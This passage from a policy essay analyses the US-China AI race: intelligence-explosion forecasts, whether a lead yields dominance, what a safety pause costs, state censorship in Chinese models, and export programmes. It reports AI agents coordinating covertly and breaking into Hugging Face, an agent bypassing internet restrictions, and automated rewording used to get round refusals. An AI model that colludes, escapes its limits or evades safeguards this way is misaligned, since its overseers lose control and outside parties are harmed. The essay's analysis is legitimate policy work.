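return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

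Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research, which compares their growth, is 1. From Epoch's data, they put the effect of efficiency on capability, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 6.5. Self-improvement would accelerate if the product of these two numbers and the effect of capability on research productivity exceeded 1. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

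The actual gain per point seems to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

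The result is sensitive to the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, which in the same formula lower the threshold from 15% to between 8% and 13%. If the threshold is 8%, the engineers' 9% would already be enough. The calculation is better evidence that the process is somewhere near the threshold than that it is safely below it. Chan and colleagues similarly think that automation hasn't yet produced large enough gains to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

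They also estimate that after full automation, a single leading developer would have enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people that such companies employ. By their estimate, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed it. At that pace, a seven-month lag would equal nearly six years of progress at today's rate.

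### What could slow it down

There could be many other obstacles, including limited compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows yet whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, but small experiments may miss what matters at full size.

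Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a leader seven months ahead might complete only two full runs before the follower reached the level where the leader began. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but it isn't clear how much either could speed up progress.

Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the final limits, and they think China may have an advantage in some of these. These limits make a runaway lead less likely, but a shortage of compute for experiments would probably hurt China more than the United States, because American companies have several times as many chips.

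AI may also speed up only part of the work, and there may be a limit to how much that part can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, where AI can at most double the efficiency. They think rapid self-improvement is more likely in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in work that needs judgement or evidence from the physical world. An American lead could then become enormous in mathematics but stay modest in diplomacy, manufacturing or persuasion, which are closer to what a country would need to spread its values.

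These papers cast some doubt on Drexel's remark in June that even many bullish researchers were increasingly sceptical of takeoff. He names no researchers, and most of the evidence since then suggests otherwise. In November the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published a forecast called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references.

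That isn't a consensus. People who write about intelligence explosions are more likely than most to take them seriously, and some work for companies that benefit from the excitement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey that asked how likely it was that growth in effective compute (a measure that combines chips with better methods) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among skilled forecasters. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that some AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, a takeoff might not follow, because diminishing returns could still slow a fully automated laboratory.

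### From a lead in AI to power over rivals

Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether such a lead would be decisive, because as long as the United States and China can destroy each other's cities, neither can simply impose its political system on the other.

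Some analysts worry that very advanced AI could remove this protection by finding the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that stops every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the opposing view of the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, which protects them from hacking.

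The leader also needs time to build what its AI designs. An AI may design a missile defence in a week, but people and machines still have to build, test and deploy thousands of interceptors. If that takes several years, a follower seven months behind in AI will have similar design abilities long before the leader has finished. A lead in cyber weapons is more dangerous in this respect, because a country can use them as soon as they work.

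The rival could also attack before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw its rival trying to gain dominance through AI could sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should expect such an attempt to succeed. On this theory, a follower could prevent the leader from dominating it without catching up.

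Critics reply that the threat would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A bid for superintelligence is harder to recognize than a missile launch because it has no obvious starting point, and sabotage might delay a project by only a few months. The more recent papers support part of this criticism. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their most advanced systems internally first, so research could become largely automated without outsiders noticing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A rival might therefore strike too late, or attack a project that would never have given anyone a decisive advantage.

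Sabotage is a serious reason to doubt that a lead would turn into dominance, but it is hardly reassuring. Arbel and Tokson fear that a state expecting to lose its defences might even prefer a nuclear strike to waiting.

Even a successful bid might not spread the winning country's original values. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to weaken checks on power both within and between states. A few officials or executives with privileged access to the best systems could pressure institutions, and a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate. An American victory could therefore give great power to people whom American institutions no longer constrained. Neither country's values would prevail if people lost control of the AI.

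### Whether the leader can afford to slow down

The leader has a reason to use part of its lead for safety work, because it could lose control of its AI. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated over an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues treat this as an early example of AI acting outside the limits its makers intended.

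Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to pace its progress, and has asked for "an extra year or two". American estimates of China's lag in 2026 were mostly much shorter than that, and even the projection that assumed tighter restrictions on China reached only nine months.

Some simple arithmetic shows what a lead of this size can buy. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, while the follower continues at full speed. The follower gains 1 − s months of progress on the leader every month, so the lead lasts

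L / (1 − s)

months. With an eight-month lead, a leader at half speed stays in front for 16 months, in which it does eight months' worth of work. At three-quarters speed it stays in front for 32 months and does 24 months' worth. In both cases it gains exactly eight extra months, the same as if it had stopped completely. However the leader spreads out the delay, it can't gain more time than its lag without losing first place.

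A leader that was seven to nine months ahead would end up three to five months behind if it took an extra year, and 15 to 17 months behind if it took two. This assumes that the follower could maintain its pace on its own. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distilling American models or on seeing what works, they would slow down too, and the leader could delay somewhat longer without losing its lead. Theft would shorten the delay it could take. Abiri concludes from *AI 2027* that a leaked model can eliminate an advantage in safety.

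The delays of 2026 were much shorter than the one Amodei wants. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

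Two weeks is about 6% of an eight-month lead. The pauses also affected only particular companies, and the American industry as a whole kept releasing stronger models through the autumn. As long as several American companies are close to the frontier, one of them can pause for a while without the country losing much of its lead. But a single company's pause also gains the country little time, because the others carry on towards the same dangers. A pause long enough to satisfy Amodei would need all the leading companies to take part.

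It would also need either a longer lead or Chinese participation. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about as much extra time as its chief executive wants. If the leader used its whole lead for safety, it would have no time left for spreading values. If both countries agreed to slow down, the leader could gain the extra time and still keep its lead. Rendall and colleagues argue for trying cooperation, partly because China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence and an American sprint could provoke it into doing so.

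An agreement would have to cover research inside the companies, because a state that suspected its rival of secretly automating research would have little reason to wait. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, and mentions monthly limits on capability growth as a possible restriction. Chan and colleagues want companies to tell governments and independent auditors how much of their research is done by AI. Such reports would help Washington and Beijing check their own companies, but each would still need a way to verify what the other's companies were doing.

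How much a leader loses by slowing down also depends on the growth curve. On the 1/(T − t) curve, a leader seven months ahead would have eight times the follower's capability one month before T. If it had earlier spent four of those months on safety, it would be three months ahead and have four times the follower's capability. That is still a large advantage, but anyone who thought only the eightfold one was decisive would refuse to give up the four months. When growth levels off, the same delay barely reduces the leader's advantage. The people who most expect an intelligence explosion therefore have the strongest reasons both to want more time for safety and to fear giving a rival time to catch up.

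## Whether AI models carry national values to their users

A country without a decisive AI lead could still spread its values through the models that people abroad use, but only if the models express those values and users adopt and keep them. There is good evidence that Chinese models shield the Chinese government from criticism, especially in Chinese. The evidence that American models promote American values is weaker, and nobody has shown that using either country's models permanently changes a society's values.

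### How values get into a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Opinions that are common in the text become likely in the model's answers. A government that controls its country's media can therefore influence models made by companies it has no power over.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the Chinese state's influence on AI training text in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages from about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from a Communist Party study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and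 institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by leaving those sites out.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open American model, extra training on Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. State-controlled news that didn't follow a script had a smaller effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the version trained on scripted articles answered no and referred to China's "people's democracy".

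After this first stage, developers train the model to give the answers they want. People rate its answers, or another model rates them according to written rules, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The raters' opinions and the company's instructions to them can affect the result. Some developers have a political aim from the start. The makers of Teuken, a German model, designed it to reflect European values better than models built mainly on English text.

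A company can also put standing instructions or a separate filter around the finished model, but these apply only to the company's own service. Restrictions trained into the weights are copied along with them, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. These trained restrictions therefore matter more abroad for open-weight models, which most leading Chinese developers publish.

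### What the two governments require

China's main rules on model content are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu describe the rules and their enforcement in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

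The official list of core socialist values has 12 items, including democracy, freedom and equality, so the phrase alone gives a developer little guidance. The bans are more specific, and the government has ways to enforce them. Before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. It must also use lawful training data, and screen and retrain its models to prevent illegal output. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

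The regulator can fine companies or shut them down. Its staff have audited models by checking how often the models respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

American law has nothing comparable for models sold to the public. The closest measure is Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI", which President Trump signed in July 2025 on the same day as his order on AI exports. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and their developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract. The order could still affect public models if companies prefer not to maintain a separate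 version for the government.

The order calls for neutrality, but its examples of bias are all progressive ideas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A future administration could choose different examples. The purpose of China's rule is much more stable because the party that wrote it doesn't face competitive elections.

### Differences between Chinese and American models

The broadest comparison is by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages per model. They didn't mention politics, because models answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the model that wrote it and asked the model to rate how favourable the description was on a five-point scale. They then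 compared the ratings of figures associated with different causes, such as human rights or nationalisation.

The models' ratings differed by region, with Western models relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Buyl and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between the United States and China when they compared American models working in English with Chinese models working in Chinese. The American models gave much better ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

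That comparison changes the country and the language at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributes. Differences between regions were generally similar to differences between the regions' main languages. The models from Arab countries also stood out more than the Chinese ones, which suggests that a model can have a distinctive political outlook without coming from a country that leads in AI.

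Pan and Xu measured censorship more directly. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations for most models. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. All the models with results in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

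Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that test. Differences in model quality probably don't explain the overall pattern, because the gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

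Models can also censor by leaving information out of their answers, which a count of refusals misses. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply on only 12. But the model's visible reasoning often contained information that its answer left out, particularly when the question concerned the Chinese government or contained calls to mobilise. A user who saw only the answer would have had no sign that anything was missing.

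In September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives at a rate of 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

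The agency is no more neutral on this subject than on the size of the American lead, and it had to decide which narratives counted as misleading. But Pan and Xu found a similar divide with different questions. In CAISI's figures, the effect is notably small in English, where 19 out of 20 answers did not repeat the party's line even though the questions were about China.

### Language, subject and version

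CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages with a larger set of questions. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. In Spanish and Arabic, its answers were censored very little. Most of the people whose values China might hope to change don't use chatbots in Chinese, so the model is least censored for many of them.

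American models also answer differently in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in English and Chinese. People who compared the answers found the Chinese one more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. On questions that weren't about China, their choices were no different from chance. The researchers found the same tendency in newer models.

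They also tested models on 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the state had more control over the media, models described the government more favorably in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it fits the Chinese case. A country can apparently get some of its official views into foreign models without leading in AI. An American lead would therefore not stop people who use American models in Chinese from encountering Beijing's version of events.

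Chinese models can also repeat other governments' views. The think tank CEPA describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Its answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several in Russian repeated the Kremlin's claims or added misleading details. An Estonian report found that DeepSeek inserted official Chinese positions into answers about the war without being asked. In an answer about the killings in Bucha, it added that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue.

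Liu and colleagues ran the most informative test of what Chinese models protect. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, in matching versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Only the names of the cities and the government changed. Chinese models refused the versions set in China substantially more often. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them state an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

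If these results hold generally, a Brazilian who asks a Chinese model for help with a march in São Paulo is much more likely to get it than someone planning a march in Beijing. The model would protect the Chinese government from its own citizens but do little to persuade Brazilians that governments in general should restrict protest. That would suit Beijing's stated wish for each country to follow its own political path, but it would fall far short of spreading party authority worldwide.

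Liu and colleagues found much less evidence of a national difference when they compared the two countries' models overall. The gap in refusal rates between American and Chinese models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But with only four models from each country, about a quarter of random groupings of the eight would produce a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, so whether a study finds a national difference can depend on which models it includes.

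Censorship also changes between versions, so foreign users who stay with one Chinese company may meet different restrictions from one release to the next. CAISI found the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 more censored than any other Chinese model it had tested, including the original R1 from January. The version of ChatGLM in Pan and Xu's study predated the Interim Measures and refused to answer much less often than the Chinese models released after them. The rules may explain the difference, but so could ChatGLM's academic origins.

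### Whether American models promote American values

Drexel calls the principles that American companies publish for their models "often only window dressing". Even principles that a company takes seriously need not be national ones. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, a list of rules for rating the model's answers, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It also included instructions to consider non-Western perspectives. Many Americans and many Europeans would agree with most of the list, and Anthropic can change it without the US government's approval.

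It is useful to call a company's principles American values if American companies broadly share them and foreign users would otherwise get different ones. American companies disagree on many political questions. Buyl and colleagues found that American models differed significantly in how they rated figures with progressive views. Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and Claude often declines to take sides, while xAI's Grok almost always gives an opinion when asked for one.

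Free expression should be a better candidate, since it has wide support in the United States and the Chinese government restricts it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested something close to it in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board asked eight American and two Chinese models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. It compared five places that punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

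The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. The Board sent the requests in English from Australia, where no such restrictions apply. The table lists refusal rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Developer's country | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | United States | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
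| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

A model's country of origin does not predict these results well. Claude Sonnet had a larger gap than either Chinese model, and it refused nearly half the requests about Taiwan. When the Board requested five flyers against President Trump and five against Xi Jinping, it wrote all of the first set and none of the second. Gemini 3 Pro refused one request because Thai law forbids insulting the king.

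The study used only two kinds of request to measure this gap, and the Board couldn't determine what caused it. Models' explanations for their refusals aren't reliable. The most likely reason is probably caution about users' safety and local law. This caution is a company's preference, and in countries where criticism is dangerous, it can work against the American value of free speech.

Liberal values were easier to see when the Board asked for opinions. Models that gave one were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, often citing democratic values or civic duty. Llama 4 Maverick always advised against supporting the restrictive governments, usually citing human rights. But the models were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, mainly because of the danger, so a foreign user might learn from such a model that democracy is good but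 be discouraged from demanding it.

### Removing built-in values

The publisher of an open-weight model can't stop others from changing the model's values. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. The retraining used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics, which is very little data compared with what it takes to train such a model originally. Perplexity reported that in its own tests, the new version answered the censored questions without losing reasoning ability.

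Users can sometimes get round the restrictions without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues used a program that reworded each refused request up to 64 times, and found that the models that refused most often weren't the hardest to get round. But few ordinary users will try that hard, and rewording doesn't help people who don't realise that an answer left something out.

Developers who build on a Chinese model may keep its restrictions without noticing. Pan and Xu mention such concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's censorship also passes to models distilled from it. Some of those models started from Qwen, so they may already have had restrictions. A follower could still easily copy some of the leader's politics if it trains on everything the leader's model produces, rather than selecting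 answers as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude's.

Foreign governments can replace built-in values as well as remove them. The experiment with Llama 2 shows that a small amount of text can be enough to make a small American model friendlier to an authoritarian government. The Saudi company Silma built its Arabic model on Google's open Gemma. On Buyl and colleagues' map of political positions, Silma's model is at the conservative and nationalist end, while Google's Gemini is far towards the progressive end. The comparison is rough because Gemma and Gemini are different models, but it suggests that local training can move a model a long way from its American starting point.

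Singapore's national AI programme has built SEA-LION models by training open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba further on South-East Asian languages. A government that can switch base models in this way depends less on any one country's norms. Most governments will do less than Singapore, and they will find closed American models harder to adapt than open Chinese ones, which may make the American models less attractive.

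### What conversations do to users

AI can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems kept their advantage after the experts used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them.

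The AI's advantage seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If speed and volume explain most of the effect, a model several months behind the frontier should also be able to persuade people, so the leader would have no monopoly on persuasion even while its lead lasted.

These experiments measured how persuasive AI can be when someone directs it to persuade, but most people who ask a chatbot about a recipe or a spreadsheet receive no political argument. *Biased AI Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) came closer to ordinary use by having people discuss political choices with models that had a partisan slant. Participants tended to move towards the model's position, even when it went against their own party.

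Censorship works differently, because it withholds information without arguing for anything. Pan and Xu expect it to matter most for users who know little about politics and want basic facts. Someone who knows about Liu Xiaobo will probably recognize a false answer about him, but a student who has never heard of him may believe it.

There is less evidence on how long such effects last. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), found that a short conversation reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect hadn't faded two months later. But a conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, which evidence can undermine. Whether a government should be free to censor its critics is largely a question of values, and people's answers may depend more on their upbringing and the views of people around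 them.

Repeated use could add up to more than one conversation does. Suppose using a model moves a person's opinion by one point a month, on some scale, and the person keeps a fraction r of the accumulated shift from each month to the next. The total shift then levels off at

1 / (1 − r)

points. If r is 0.8, it levels off at five points. Once the person switches to a rival's model with no slant, the shift shrinks by a fifth every month, and after a year only about 7% of it remains. If r is 0.98, nearly 80% remains after a year. In the first case, values would hardly outlast the lead that spread them, while in the second they might survive long after the rival had caught up.

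Nobody knows which value of r is realistic for political values. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so no study could have followed users for much more than four years. Even a lasting change in individual users wouldn't necessarily change a society, because users also hear from family, teachers and the local media, and many will use models from both countries. If a generation learned history from one country's model at school, its views might be harder to change later, but the first children who could have learned this way are still growing up.

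## How leadership turns into influence abroad

A country can spread its values through a model only to people who use it, and people don't always use the best one. It can also gain influence abroad by supplying data centres, selling surveillance equipment or writing rules that others adopt. These channels differ in how long they take to work, whether they need the most capable models, and whether their effects last once a rival has caught up.

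### Which models the world uses

Nobody has complete figures on which models people use worldwide, and the partial figures differ on which country is ahead. China does best among software developers. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, ranks models by how much text they process. Graylin reports that four of its six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that month that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face. By Graylin's figures, developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models on them.

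Both measures leave out most of the use of American models. OpenRouter doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic. Its ranking can also give a few coding programs that run all day more weight than thousands of people asking short questions. Hugging Face can count only models that people can download, which excludes nearly all the leading American ones. Its download counts also don't measure how many people use a model, since one download may serve a whole ministry and an automated test may download the same file every night.

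Chan says that selling access to closed models has made American companies far more successful commercially than Chinese ones. But revenue understates how much Chinese models are used, because they are free to download and Chinese companies charge about a tenth as much for the access they do sell. Even if customers bought equal amounts of access from both, American companies would earn about ten times as much.

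The regional evidence is thinner. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing products, and DeepSeek's share in Africa can still be small if its share elsewhere is very small. Graylin writes that Chinese open models are becoming the standard base for national AI projects across China's 150 or so Belt and Road partner countries, but he gives no count of such projects. In South-East Asia, the best-documented case is Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which has built on both American and Chinese models.

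Many people use Chinese models without knowing it. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, presented its Composer 2 model as its own, but the model was adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Guests ask it about problems such as a broken shower, which don't involve Chinese politics, and Airbnb decides what it may discuss. Such use increases China's market share without obviously increasing its influence.

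A country gains influence abroad fastest when people there use its models, but this influence is also the easiest to lose. A country can win customers within weeks of releasing a model and lose them as quickly. Among Cursor's users in 2025, the most popular model changed nearly every month.

### Why a follower can spread faster

The best model is worth buying only if its better answers justify the extra cost. Suppose a tax office wants to sort a million letters. An American model costs $10,000 and gets 2% of them wrong, while a Chinese model costs $1,000 and gets 4% wrong. The American model prevents 20,000 mistakes for an extra $9,000, or 45 cents each. If a clerk can correct a mistake for less than that, the office should buy the Chinese model.

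Now suppose both models improve, and the American one gets 0.5% wrong and the Chinese one 1%. At the same prices, a customer who chooses the American model now pays $1.80 for each mistake it prevents. The American model still makes half as many mistakes, but its lead is worth less for this job. Customers with harder problems or more expensive mistakes, such as a bank defending its network, would still pay for the best model. For routine office work, a steady Chinese lag of several months may matter less every year.

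Open weights give the follower another advantage. Chinese companies are short of chips, but when they publish a model, users supply the computers to run it. The smallest models run on laptops and phones. A foreign ministry can keep its data at home, adapt the model to its language and go on using it even if relations with China worsen.

The leader has less reason to publish its weights. It sells a model that nobody else has, and publishing the weights would end the income that pays for the next one. A follower gives up less, because few customers would pay a premium for the second-best model anyway. Chan notes some American exceptions, including Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, and suggests that Congress consider incentives for more open releases.

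Chinese companies publish their models for different commercial reasons. According to Graylin, Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its products. He doesn't think Beijing directs open releases as a national strategy, though it can intervene when it sees important interests at stake. Alibaba has been debating whether to protect its revenue instead of publishing its models openly. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

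### Whether China is ahead in diffusion

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, predicted in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country leading in different parts of AI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar division, in which the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption, low prices and becoming the developing world's preferred supplier of infrastructure.

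It isn't certain that China is winning its bet. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three surveys of AI use in the two countries and finds that they contradict each other.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use overall | 56% | 57% |
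| McKinsey, March 2025 | Regular use for work | 25% | 15% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

McKinsey's figures are for Greater China and North America. The surveys cover different groups at different dates, so they could all be roughly right. Microsoft's percentages put the United States well ahead by share of the population, but they imply that China has more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million.

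China's advantage is clearer in factories. In 2024 it had about two million industrial robots in operation, more than five times as many as the United States. American companies are stronger in cloud computing, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have more than half the world market. CSIS adds that some American AI adoption depends on Chinese open models, so it is misleading to count it as a purely American success.

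These figures mostly describe what happens inside the two countries. A robot in Shenzhen may make Chinese goods cheaper, but it doesn't expose anyone in Kenya to Chinese political norms. For influence abroad, the stronger evidence for Kahl's forecast is that American companies dominate the cloud while Chinese companies dominate open models. If he is right, both countries will face competition, but each could still have lasting influence through the part of the technology it supplies.

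### Data centres and export packages

Data centres take longer to spread than models, but customers replace them less often, so an early supplier might keep its position after its models have lost their lead. The US government is trying to secure that position for American companies through the American AI Exports Program, which carries out President Trump's export order of July 2025. In November 2026, the administration renamed it the American SI Exports Program to match its new term for AI, "super intelligence".

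Companies in the programme form consortia that each offer a complete package, from chips to applications. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the government presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States. When choosing among packages, it favours those for markets where American involvement could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology.

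The American AI Exports program received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). That was three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), but officials warned that they were short of staff for the growing work of commercial diplomacy. On 16 November, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

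The consortia now have official backing, but they still need buyers. In *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, Stan (2026) explains that American diplomats will offer foreign governments a menu of the consortia's packages. Packages chosen by the US government get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

Almost 16 months passed between Trump's order and the first list. By then, Chinese models had overtaken every American model on sale when he signed it, according to Epoch's index. The packages can include newer models, so the programme needs American companies to have something better to offer when the contracts come up, whichever advance it comes from. Staying ahead without a break is therefore more useful than having a model that Chinese developers take a long time to match.

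A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering every layer. These packages, which the law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes as tailored to specific export opportunities, may be easier to sell. But a customer who buys only American chips does not have to run American models on them, so the programme may increase technology sales but do less to spread American values.

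The largest recent deal shows that values may play little part in such deals. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce said it would authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*). Up to 200,000 would go to data centres that American companies operate, and the rest to Qatar's national AI company. The announcement describes conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks. It mentions none on free expression or elections, although Qatar is a monarchy that restricts both.

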